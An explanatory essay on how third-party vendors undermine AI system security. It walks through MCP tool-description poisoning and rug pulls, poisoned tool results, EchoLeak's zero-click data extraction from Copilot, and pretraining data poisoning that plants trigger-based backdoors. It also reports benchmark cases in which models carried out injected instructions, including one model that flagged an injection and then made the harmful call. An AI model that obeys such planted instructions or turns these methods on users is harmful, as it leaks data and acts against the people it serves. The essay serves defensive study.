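# Trust in vendors as a security assumption: prompt-level and data-level threats in AI systems that rely on third-party tools

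## What does it mean to trust a vendor in an AI system?

Most companies that sell an AI system build only part of it. They rent a model from one firm and computing from another, connect the two with free software that volunteers maintain, and buy data and testing elsewhere. The product's security depends on all these vendors being honest, competent and free of intruders. Security engineers call this dependence trust, and they treat it as an assumption, something the designer takes as given because she cannot check it or has chosen not to. A vendor here is any outside party that supplies a model, hosting, software, a tool, data or testing, whether or not it is paid.

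### The parts of an office assistant

Suppose a company's staff use an AI assistant to search their mail and shared files and to draft replies. An employee asks it to find a printing company's latest quote and write back accepting it. The assistant relies on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model's weights, often many billions of numbers that the developer sets during training, hold what it has learned. The text that the model reads at one time is its context. Here, the context contains the assistant's standing instructions, the employee's request and any mail or files the assistant has fetched so far, all as one continuous text.

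On its own, a language model only produces text. To do anything else, such as search a mailbox or query a database, it needs tools, which are programs or services it can call. The model writes a call, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's context, and the model uses the result to write the next call. An agent is a language model connected to tools that it can call in several steps to carry out a task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also requires that an agent keep a memory of earlier turns. Many tools come from outside the company using the agent, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call tools run by others. An MCP server sends the application a list of its tools with a description of each, and these descriptions normally go into the context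 too.

| Part of the assistant | Vendor | What the vendor can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model developer | How the model responds to any text |
| Machines that run the model | Inference host | Every request and answer, and which model really runs |
| Connecting software | Maintainers of a gateway library, which passes requests to one or more hosts | Every request, and the keys that the hosts accept |
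| Mail and file search | Operator of a tool server | Tool descriptions, search queries and results |
| Index of the files | Vector database firm | A searchable numerical form of the files |
| Training examples, reference documents | Data supplier | What the model learns or looks up |
| Usage measurement | Analytics firm | Account details and records of use |
| Quality checks | Testing firm | Sample requests and answers, sometimes a key to the model |

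Notion, which sells software for shared notes and documents, publishes an outline of an assistant much like this one. It gets some models directly from their developers and others through inference hosts. When a question requires searching the workspace, Notion converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text's meaning. It compares this with the embeddings of the workspace's pages in a vector database, currently Turbopuffer, and sends the best matches to a model along with the question. The providers change often enough that Notion keeps the current list on a separate page.

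Vendors have vendors of their own, and the chain has no obvious end. Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, reports that in October 2026 an attacker went through a cloud provider to reach development machines it ran for Fireworks AI, an inference host that Notion used.

### Trusted and trustworthy

In security writing, a trusted component is one whose failure would break the system's security claim. A trustworthy component is one that there is good evidence to rely on. Components are often trusted without such evidence. For example, a company that has never heard of the gateway library inside its assistant trusts that library completely, because every request passes through it, but has no evidence about it. Designers want few trusted components and good evidence about each. Zero trust, a design that checks each access request and grants nothing merely because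 of network location or ownership, is one attempt to reduce the number of trusted components.

The dependence is easiest to see in a security claim with a conditional form:

*If every component in the set T behaves as specified, then property P holds.*

Suppose P is "nobody outside the company can read the staff's mail". T then contains at least the inference host, the gateway library and the mail tool server, and "as specified" must include requirements such as the host discarding each request after answering it. If tᵢ means "component i behaves as specified", the claim is (t₁ ∧ t₂ ∧ … ∧ tₙ) → P. Each vendor in T adds a premise. If one premise is false, the conditional may still be true, but the company can no longer infer P from it, even if the mail happens to stay private.

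T also changes with P, so whether a vendor is trusted depends on the property in question. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) describes an example. Mixpanel supplied web analytics for the site where developers manage their use of OpenAI's models, and an attacker exported a dataset from Mixpanel. The data may have included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but according to OpenAI it contained no chats, requests, passwords or keys. Mixpanel was therefore in T for the property "outsiders cannot learn who our users are" but not for "outsiders cannot read our users' chats".

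Each additional vendor also adds a premise that can fail. Suppose ten vendors each have a 99 per cent chance of going a year without a failure that matters. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten premises hold is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. The figures are invented, and independence is doubtful, because two vendors may well rent from the same cloud provider. Shared suppliers make failures cluster, which somewhat raises the chance of a year with no failures but means that more vendors tend to fail together in the other years.

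Companies rarely state the assumptions behind their claims, but a reader can often infer them. Notion tells enterprise customers that most of its models run with zero data retention, meaning that the provider keeps no data after generating a response. Notion can enforce its own page permissions, but it cannot check what a provider stores, so this claim relies on a contract. Cornelißen recounts that after the attack on Fireworks, Notion told customers that Fireworks had kept some data despite a contractual promise to keep none.

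In EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026), Fireworks' chief executive, Lin Qiao, explains that the company's account-wide zero-retention setting is off by default and does not erase batch files that a customer uploaded earlier. This may or may not explain what happened to Notion, but it shows a problem with trusting a vendor to behave "as specified". The vendor and customer can, in good faith, have different specifications in mind, and the customer's assumption is then false from the first day, even without an attack.

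### Why reading the code is not enough

Even if the gateway library is open source and the company can read the code, the company still has to trust the vendor. Thompson (1984) gave the classic reason in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Thompson's example was a compiler, a program that translates human-readable source code into the binary code that a machine runs. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each new version has to be compiled by an older one. Thompson began with a harmless consequence of this, using the example of teaching the compiler a new symbol, \v for the vertical tab. A programmer writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it once. She can then replace the 11 in the source with \v, because the installed binary already contains the translation. Every later compiler still produces 11, even though the number no longer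 appears in the source.

The attack uses the same method to insert malicious code. One piece of code planted in the compiler recognizes the source of the Unix login program and miscompiles it, so that login accepts a password known to the attacker. Anybody who read the compiler's source would notice this code, so Thompson added a second piece that recognizes the source of the compiler itself and inserts both pieces again, using the technique of a program that prints its own text. The attacker compiles this once, installs the binary as the official compiler and deletes both pieces from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source produces another corrupt compiler, which builds the secret password into login with "no trace in source anywhere".

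A reviewer who reads every line of both programs has established that the source is clean. But the security claim depends on a premise about the binary that runs, which the compiler produces from that source. The reviewer must therefore add the compiler and its supplier to T.

Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Hardly anyone could act on that, since it would mean writing one's own assembler and microcode too. He also showed only that the attack is possible, not how often anyone carries it out. An annotation to his lecture cites a doctoral dissertation that describes a partial countermeasure. The known method is, roughly, to compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler and compare the outputs. This works as long as the second compiler does not carry the same Trojan horse. It replaces a strong assumption with a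 weaker one, which is probably as much as most security measures achieve.

For the office assistant, the gap is wider than it was for Unix. Weights have no source code that a reviewer could read to learn how the model will behave, and even if the training program is sound, the data may cause problems. A customer of an inference host receives only answers, without any program to inspect.

### Four ways the premise fails

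The vendor may be malicious. Chu describes an MCP server that an agent cannot tell from a legitimate tool provider and that extracts sensitive data through instructions hidden in its tool descriptions, an attack called tool poisoning. Chu presents this as something such a server can do and names no victim in the description, so it is better read as an example of a possible attack than as a documented case.

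An honest vendor can still distribute malicious software if attackers break into its systems. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) describes such a case at Cursor, a company that makes AI software for programmers. Attackers used a stolen Fireworks access key to enter several of Cursor's internal systems, as Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) also reports. The data they exposed there contained another credential, which they used to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code, a popular coding extension, in Cursor's marketplace. The copies stayed there for about eleven hours on 29 October 2026 and exposed up to 5,000 developers to an attempt to open remote access to their machines. Fireworks had failed Cursor as a vendor, and Cursor in turn had failed those developers. The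 malicious software came from the official marketplace, and the developers could not have told from the download whether Cursor was a culprit or a victim.

A vendor's carelessness can cause harm without an attacker. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) describes a fault in September 2025 in the service through which Google hosts its own and other developers' models. Some internal proxies, machines that relay traffic, mishandled requests with a particular header. Requests and responses fell out of sync, so a response meant for one request was returned for a later one, in some cases to the wrong recipient. Claude, Llama and Mistral models were among those affected, and Google finished the repairs within five days of discovering the problem. In the terms of the office assistant example, the fault lay with the inference host and not the model developers, so a customer who had vetted only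 the model developer would not have vetted the company responsible.

In the remaining case, the vendor is honest, secure and careful, but still passes on an attacker's content. A mail search correctly returns the messages that match a query, and one of them is from a stranger who has included instructions to the assistant. Chu gives a parallel case in which an ordinary search retrieves a planted web document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later. If the search tool's specification is "return what matches", the tool has met it. Every premise is true and P still fails, so the conditional claim was false. The company can repair the claim by adding a premise that everything the tool returns is harmless, but no mail provider could honestly guarantee that. The alternative is to include in T everyone who can email the company.

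### Three routes into the assistant

A vendor can be malicious, compromised by an intruder, careless, or honestly passing on harmful content. These categories describe the vendor rather than how the harm reaches the assistant, and harm can come through the same vendor by more than one route.

Prompt-level threats work through hostile text that the model reads during a task. The text enters the context through the tool server's descriptions, search results, mail, and files. The attacker may not need access to any vendor's machines. When the text is in content that the model reads on a user's behalf, the attack is called indirect prompt injection.

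Data-level threats affect the data that a model is trained on or retrieves, as well as the data that the company has given its vendors. In data poisoning, someone plants items in the data supplier's product, which can reach the model's weights and the file index and may change how the model behaves. Data-level threats can also reach the copies of the company's own text held by the inference host, the analytics firm and the testing firm. The loss of the chats that Fireworks had kept was of this second kind, and it happened without anyone having to influence a model.

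A compromise of vendor software or credentials can affect the gateway library, the tool server's code and the keys to accounts with the host. It may not involve the model at all. Secure Blink (2026) reports a breach at Braintrust, a firm that customers use to evaluate AI systems, in a cloud account that held the customers' keys to their model providers. A testing firm needs such keys to send questions to the model, so it can put its customers at risk even if it sees only sample questions.

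Sometimes a vendor enters T because one employee chose its software, without anyone deciding to admit the vendor. In Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*, the attacker started from Context.ai, a tool used by one employee of the hosting company Vercel, then took over that employee's Google Workspace account and used it to reach some of Vercel's systems.

Other classifications draw similar distinctions. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) uses the list of ten risks published by OWASP, a community body for web security. It keeps prompt injection, supply-chain vulnerabilities, and data and model poisoning as separate entries, and matches each to a different family of older web weaknesses. The list also has a separate entry for disclosure of sensitive information, which the division into three routes counts as data-level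 when a vendor holds the data.

Chu makes a stronger claim for separating these kinds of threat, with a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack localised at another. The theorem covers only localised attacks, and real attacks often cross layers. A hostile document is a data-level threat when someone plants it in the file index and a prompt-level threat when the model reads it. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies*, Nolan (2026) reports that a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to large AI companies, came through an attack on the gateway library LiteLLM and may have exposed company and user data.

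A breach of a vendor's systems can also lead to an attack through the models it supplies. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder in July 2026 reached internal datasets and several service credentials at the company, which hosts models and datasets for public download. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered the public models. If the credentials had allowed the intruder to change public files, the breach could have become a data-level attack on everyone who downloaded a changed file.

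## How can a tool supplier's text redirect an AI agent?

A tool supplier can influence an office assistant without breaking into it, because the model uses the supplier's text to decide what to do next.

Indirect prompt injection is older than MCP. In *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), Greshake and colleagues showed that text an application fetches from outside can override its developer's instructions. In their work, the text came through open-ended channels such as web pages and emails. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), a study of how agents handle text from suppliers, points out that MCP added fixed fields that every connected supplier fills in.

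### One tool call, step by step

For example, an employee might ask the assistant to find a printing company's latest quote and accept it. The assistant searches mail through an MCP server that another firm operates.

1. The tool registers. The assistant asks the server for its tools, and the server sends each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and describes each one. The application copies all this into the model's context. The supplier's text is now in front of the model, possibly before the employee has typed anything.
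2. The employee's request joins the context, and the model chooses a tool by comparing the request with the descriptions. Descriptions from every connected server are there, so one supplier's wording can affect the use of another supplier's tool.
3. The model writes the arguments, such as the printing company's name and a range of dates. Here it relies on the supplier's descriptions of the parameters.
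4. The application sends the call to the server. The supplier learns whatever the model put in the arguments.
5. The server returns a result, and the application adds it to the context. This is more text from the supplier, and in a mail search it includes text by anyone who has written to the employee.
6. The model reads the whole context again and either writes another call, in this case to send the acceptance, or answers the employee. The earlier descriptions and results normally remain in the context.

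The supplier's text reaches the model through the tool description, the parameter descriptions and the result. MCP sets no limit on a description's length or content. Shaikh and Montaruli examined the code of eleven frameworks, which are software libraries for connecting models to tools, and found that all eleven pass descriptions to the model without checking their content.

### Why a description can work as a command

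The application joins the description, the request and the email into the one continuous text of the context, then converts it into tokens, short pieces of text represented by numbers. Let *s* be the standing instructions, *d* the tool descriptions, *u* the employee's request and *r* the results so far. The model receives one sequence,

*x = s ⊕ d ⊕ u ⊕ r*,

where ⊕ means joining end to end, and computes P(next token | *x*), a probability for each token that could come next. A tool call is a run of such tokens in an agreed format. Any token in *x* can change the probabilities, whoever wrote it.

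Developers mark where each part of the input begins and train models to give the standing instructions more weight. But the marks are tokens too, and the learned tendency to favor the standing instructions can hold for most texts and fail for some. A standard language model receives everything in one sequence, whereas a programmer can send a query and a customer's name to a database separately, so that the database never runs the name as part of the query, whatever the customer types.

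A developer could not simply train the model to ignore every instruction in a tool's text, because honest suppliers write instructions too. Shaikh and Montaruli collected 125 harmless tool descriptions and found several that direct the model to a neighbouring tool, for example "Use read_text_file instead". Whether such an instruction is legitimate depends on who wrote it and what that person is entitled to ask for, and the text does not reliably show either.

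### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept statistics about its use. Users could also name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the file that held the company's billing records, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the records.

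The compiler was the deputy, a program that has its own authority and acts on other people's requests. It used authority it had for one purpose on behalf of someone who lacked that authority. The access check worked as designed by confirming that the compiler could write to the file.

An AI office assistant is in much the same position. It has the employee's access to mail and files, while the operator of a currency converter has none. Suppose the converter's description includes an instruction to attach a contract to the next outgoing message, and the model follows it. The mail system receives a valid request from the employee's own assistant and sends the contract. Hardy's user could choose only a file name, but a tool supplier can write anything ordinary language can express, so the possible damage extends as far as the agent's permissions.

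Chu traces every tool-layer attack in the literature he surveyed to a single cause, which he calls principal trust inversion. In security writing, a principal is a party on whose authority a program acts, so the term seems to describe a problem closely related to Hardy's.

### Poisoned descriptions

Tool poisoning can use a tool's name or parameter text as well as its description. Invariant Labs, a security company, disclosed the attack in April 2025 with demonstrations against the Claude Desktop application and Cursor. The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

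In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built the first large benchmark to test whether poisoned tool descriptions can redirect a model. They wrote poisoned tools to accompany 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, using language models for the drafts and checking each case by hand. In each test, the model receives the real descriptions, one poisoned description and a harmless request. The harmful act always uses one of the real tools, such as the server's own file reader. The paper reports 1,348 cases, although its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

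In 224 of the cases, the poisoned tool resembles something the user wants, such as a clock, and its description contains an instruction to do something unrelated first. In 548, the tool is disguised as a background process, and its description gives a rule for what must happen before other tools run. In the remaining 725, a rule changes an argument in a call to another tool, such as the recipient of an email. This last method worked best, with an average success rate of 46.7 per cent, compared with 36.7 per cent for the imitation tools and 26.7 per cent for the background processes. Wang and colleagues think a changed argument is harder for the model to detect because the model is still calling the tool the user wanted.

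Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5 per cent of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8 per cent. The failed attacks are not very reassuring, because most failed through luck more than safety, with the model carrying on with the user's request as though the instruction were not there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3 per cent.

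A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that the location of the text matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues took attack texts that other researchers had written for tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. Against the model Qwen3-8b with step-by-step reasoning switched on, the moved texts succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 41.8 per cent for texts written as descriptions. Their explanation, which they did not test separately, is that a result is the newest text in the context when the model acts, while a description is one of many and has to state when it applies. Whatever the cause, a company that has tested its assistant only against poisoned results has learned little about poisoned descriptions.

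### A tool that nobody calls

None of the successful MCPTox attacks requires the poisoned tool to run. This is implicit poisoning, in which a tool that is never called changes how the agent uses other tools. It works because the application gives the model descriptions of all connected tools, including those the current request doesn't need. If a company connected a tool for a trial and forgot about it, the model would still receive its description.

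The attack is hard to investigate because the log of tool calls shows only legitimate tools, and a reviewer who reads the poisoned tool's code may find only a working unit converter. The harmful part is the tool's description, which most people would regard as documentation.

In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of such descriptions. One language model proposes a description, another judges whether it looks malicious, and a third stands in for the agent under attack on a set of trial requests. The first model then uses both results to revise the description over a few rounds. The researchers tested this method on the 548 background-process cases from MCPTox, with 12 model settings. The success rate rose from 59.5 per cent with handwritten descriptions to 82.9 per cent with tuned ones on o1-mini, and from 44.8 to 78.4 per cent on DeepSeek-V3, but barely changed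 on DeepSeek-R1, from 66.0 to 66.7 per cent. The tuned descriptions were also harder to detect. With o1-mini as its model, one detection method flagged 17.2 per cent of the handwritten descriptions but only 1.0 per cent of the tuned ones, and the rate for a stricter method fell from 77.4 to 31.4 per cent.

The paper's headline figure, 84.2 per cent on GPT-3.5-turbo, needs some caution. Li and colleagues give 48.2 per cent as the rate for handwritten attacks on that model. MCPTox reports between 1.2 and 6.8 per cent for the same model and type of attack, and two researchers worked on both papers. So something in the set-up changed, and that change may explain part of the improvement on this model. The other gains look more solid, although each comes from a single run.

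### A description that changes after approval

Even if a company reads every tool description before connecting a server and finds nothing wrong, its approval covers only the text it read. The server can send a different description in the next session, either because the operator planned this or because an intruder has broken into the server. Security researchers call the planned version, in which the tool behaves well until people trust it, a rug pull.

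Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that compares a tool's new description with its old one. They reported this to the maintainers of MCP's software development kit, who rejected the report and said that the protection against rug pulls is "host-side review of tool calls", which leaves the job to whoever builds the application. Microsoft rejected a related report about AutoGen, its framework for building agents, saying that AutoGen "explicitly documents MCP servers as trusted". The security claim therefore depends on every connected server being trustworthy, and the customer has to judge whether that is true.

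*When the Manual Lies*, by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), offers some evidence on altered tools. In its benchmark, MCP-TDP, the attacker either adds a new tool with a poisoned description or alters the description of an existing, trusted tool. The attack succeeded in 95.2 per cent of runs with altered tools and 82.8 per cent with new ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to a bias in favour of familiar tools, but the wording alone could account for it, since the new tools' descriptions present the harmful step as a requirement and the altered ones present it as routine maintenance. The benchmark also does not test whether anyone would notice the change, because the model sees only the altered version.

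### Poisoned results

The model receives a tool's result after a call, just before deciding on its next step. Even an honest server can pass on an outsider's text from a mailbox, web page or document store.

An attacker who runs a malicious server must get the model to choose a tool and then act on what it returns. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured these steps separately in *A2M*, using 95 everyday tasks in an environment with 70 servers and 527 tools. They first tuned the tool's name and description to attract calls, then tuned the returned text to redirect the agent. On GLM-4.6, the model used for tuning, the agent called the malicious tool in 93.6 per cent of tasks on average. The attacks that aimed to steal information, change files or derail the agent's reasoning fully succeeded in 74.4 per cent. On four other models, without further tuning, the figures fell to 63.6 and 24.5 per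 cent.

GPT-5 called the malicious tool in 65 to 76 per cent of tasks, depending on the attack, but the attackers never got it to hand over information or change files. They did derail its reasoning in 22.0 per cent of tasks. A company can therefore infer rather little about how much harm would follow from a high rate of calls to a malicious tool, although the call itself may already disclose whatever the arguments contain.

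Some poisoned results only waste money, by sending the agent into repeated, wordy calls. These can raise the cost of a task to many times the normal level: 32.4 times on GLM-4.6, and an average of 2.7 times on the other four models.

### What the success rates measure

Four of these studies put instructions mainly in tool descriptions, and all four tested the model DeepSeek-R1. Their results for it range from 3.6 to 90 per cent.

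| Study | Test | What counts as success | Range across models | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPTox, Wang and colleagues | Tools from 45 real servers, 20 model settings | The model writes a call to a legitimate tool that would do the harm | 5.1–72.8% | 70.9% |
| MCP-ITP, Li and colleagues | 548 MCPTox cases with tuned descriptions, 12 model settings | The model calls the tool that the attacker chose | 7.4–84.2% | 66.7% |
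| MCP-TDP, Liu and colleagues | 32 cases, 8 models, 5 runs of each case | Investigators find the harm in an isolated test environment | 72.3–99.7% | 90.0% |
| Cross-framework study, Shaikh and Montaruli | 45 scenarios, 18 models, 12 set-ups | The agent sends a harmful call, or the attacker's server receives a request | 0.4–49.7% | 3.6% |

MCPTox judges the text of a tool call without running it, so it counts as successful some attacks that might later fail for lack of permission. But it counts a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failed attack, because such a call is not stealthy. These calls made up 18.9 per cent of the failures, and most companies would want to know about them.

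MCP-TDP is stricter because scripts and human checkers look for a changed file, a network request or some other trace after each run. Shaikh and Montaruli write that earlier benchmarks, including MCP-TDP, measured only whether the model complied, but this conflicts with Liu and colleagues' own account of their method. MCP-TDP's weakness is its small size. It also reports that one model completed user requests at an average rate of 0.998, which is impossible with 160 runs because a single failure would lower the rate to 0.994. Its rates are best read as approximate.

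The cross-framework study, run in July 2026, counted 2,113 successful attacks among 9,215 runs with a clear outcome, or 22.9 per cent, and sorted them by strength of evidence. In 255 of these, a planted secret reached the attacker's server. In another 487, a request arrived without the secret. In the other 1,371, the evidence is a harmful call that the agent sent. Counting only the stolen secrets would give a rate of about 2.8 per cent, but that would be too low. In 1,067 runs, the agent sent its call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which the researchers had built only to record the call, though a real attacker would have had no reason to stop there.

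Differences in what counts as success don't explain DeepSeek-R1's results, because MCP-TDP defines success strictly and still gives it the highest rate of all. The attack texts, tools and surrounding software also differ, and the model version may too. DeepSeek-R1 may also have rarely managed to use tools in the cross-framework set-up, which would make it look resistant. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that they did not measure how often the agents completed their tasks without an attack. It's hard to say which of these factors matters most.

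Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies. In the cross-framework study, attack success depended far more on the model than on the framework. Success rates ranged from 0.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 per cent for Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the twelve framework set-ups fell between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. The Fable 5 figure excludes runs that ended in an error, mostly because the provider's content filter stopped them. If all of those runs had been successful attacks, the figure would be 13.5 per cent.

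A model's vulnerability probably depends more on how its developer trains it than on how capable it is. Some results fit the older benchmarks' claim that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. In MCPTox, switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-8b's rate from 14.0 to 41.8 per cent, and in the cross-framework study Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor, at 43.7 against 21.6 per cent. But the newest Claude models stayed below 2 per cent, while two from the previous generation were at 12.5 and 14.5 per cent.

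The low rates might understate those models' vulnerability, because the scenarios come from published attacks, and Shaikh and Montaruli note that newer models may have seen similar ones in training. MCP-ITP suggests that an attacker who tunes the text to the target succeeds more often, but it tested only older models. Recognizing an attack also doesn't always prevent it. In four of the ten runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 failed, the model wrote that it had found a prompt injection and then made the harmful call.

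### EchoLeak

In the benchmarks, researchers play the malicious supplier. EchoLeak, by contrast, involved an honest supplier. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and files. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs found that an outsider could extract data from Copilot by sending a single email, as Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak*.

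The EchoLeak attack entered Copilot's context the same way an ordinary result does. An outsider's email contained instructions for the assistant, and Copilot took in the email along with the company's private material. In attacks of this kind, Willison (2025) explains, the instructions make the model put private data into a web address on the attacker's server, and any request for that address delivers the data. Usually somebody has to click the link, but EchoLeak needed no click. It also had to get past a classifier that Microsoft had built to catch such emails and a filter that removed links.

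Copilot was a confused deputy here, because it had permission to read the company's data and the sender of the email did not. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Aim Labs' researchers making nearly the same point, that an "underprivileged email" should "not be able to relate to privileged data". The data could leave without any permission check failing, since Copilot was entitled to everything it read.

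According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025, Microsoft completed the repair in May, and the researchers published on 11 June. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It was a proven weakness in a real product, but The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that anyone used it maliciously. Customers had nothing to install because Microsoft made the repair on its side, but they also had no public warning until it was done. For at least four months, Microsoft knew that outsiders could reach a company's files through Copilot, while its customers could still assume that they couldn't.

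## How can supplied data or a supplied model carry an attack?

The email in EchoLeak could affect Copilot only while it was in the context. The effect of hostile text in a model's training data is harder to undo, because training on it makes small changes to the weights, which remain after the text is gone.

### Where the data comes from

Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, most of it from the public web. Fine-tuning then trains the model on far fewer examples to teach particular behaviour, such as answering politely or calling tools. An assistant may also use retrieval, which looks up documents during a task without changing the model's weights.

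| Stage | Who supplies the data | Who else could alter it | What an alteration affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Website owners, and organisations that copy the web in bulk | Anyone who can edit a page, post a comment or buy a lapsed web address | The text available for training |
| Pretraining | The model developer, after filtering | An insider or intruder at the developer | The base model and every model built on it |
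| Fine-tuning | Data firms, their contractors, other models, the customer | A dishonest contractor, or an intruder at the data firm | One tuned model |
| Retrieval | Staff, document suppliers, websites | Anyone who can add a document or get text into an agent's memory | Answers to questions that retrieve the planted item |

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could poison very large datasets at little cost. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so each user downloads the content separately. If the owner of an address lets it lapse, an attacker can buy it and replace the content. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, at roughly $60. Carlini and colleagues also considered malicious edits to Wikipedia,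 which most developers use.

Wikipedia is a small part of the web, though. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put it at 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a public training set. They looked instead at comment sections, where strangers can add text to a great many sites. They posted nothing on real sites. They took stored copies of web pages, replaced the existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the text extraction and filtering steps behind Dolma 3. The chance that a planted comment ends up in the training set is then

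P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

An attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 of them to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, or about 6,300 if they picked only pages with comments. Both estimates hold only if every comment section accepts the attacker's comment, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that defences against bots might prevent that. They also tested only one set of filters, and commercial developers may use others.

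Attackers may already be poisoning training data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) says they are, in guidance that agencies from seven other countries co-signed, but it names no victim and describes no case. The detailed evidence comes from researchers who poison their own models.

### How training plants a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. An attacker who controls some training documents can plant one in this way:

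1. The attacker picks a trigger, *t*, that ordinary text rarely contains, and a behaviour, *b*, that should follow it.
2. The attacker writes documents in which some ordinary text, *c*, leads into *t* and then *b*.
3. The documents enter the training set, scattered among the clean ones.
4. Each time training reaches a poisoned document, it adjusts the weights to make that document's tokens more probable. This raises P(*b* | *c* ⊕ *t*), the probability of the behaviour after the trigger. The ordinary text differs from one document to the next while the trigger stays the same, so the model comes to rely on the trigger.
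5. Clean documents don't contain *t*, so they do little to undo the pairing. They do keep P(*b* | *c*), the probability of the behaviour without the trigger, close to normal.

A tester who doesn't know the trigger will almost certainly try only inputs without it, and on those the model behaves like a clean one.

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports what was then the largest test of poisoning in pretraining. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. In the main comparison, every model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on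 more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The planted behaviour was writing gibberish in response to a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. According to Anthropic's account, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real one, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. An attacker might use such a backdoor to make a model useless on certain web pages.

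Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity,

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)),

which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Gibberish scores high. They compared each model's output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250, the rise passed 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents were 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

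In Anthropic's charts, the final rise with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents, it was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes, and being larger did not protect a model at either count.

Gibberish is probably one of the easier behaviours to plant, and it does limited harm. Souly and colleagues also didn't give these models the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In a related experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. The gibberish experiment shows that a small, fixed number of documents can plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but not that 250 documents would plant a dangerous one in a much larger commercial model.

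### Why the count matters more than the percentage

Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some fixed share of the training data. If the share is *f*, the training set has *T* tokens and each poisoned document has *L* tokens, the attacker needs

*n* = *fT* / *L*

documents, and *n* grows in step with *T*. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which allows a comparison:

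| Model and training text | Documents needed at a fixed 0.1% | Documents needed at a fixed 0.0035% | Documents that sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | 7,100 | 250 | 250 |
| 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 155,000 | 5,400 | 250 |

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, a developer can't dilute the poison by collecting more clean text. Collecting text from more sites also gives an attacker more places to plant poisoned documents.

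Anthropic argues that the finding is of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty is getting any document into a training set. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could simply make the page longer. The figure of 250 documents should not be combined directly with the estimate for web comments, because the comments that Graf and colleagues planted averaged 37.5 words of ordinary English, while the 250 documents were long and full of nonsense. Some developers have a model rewrite their training text, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from gibberish but left about two-thirds of planted false claims intact.

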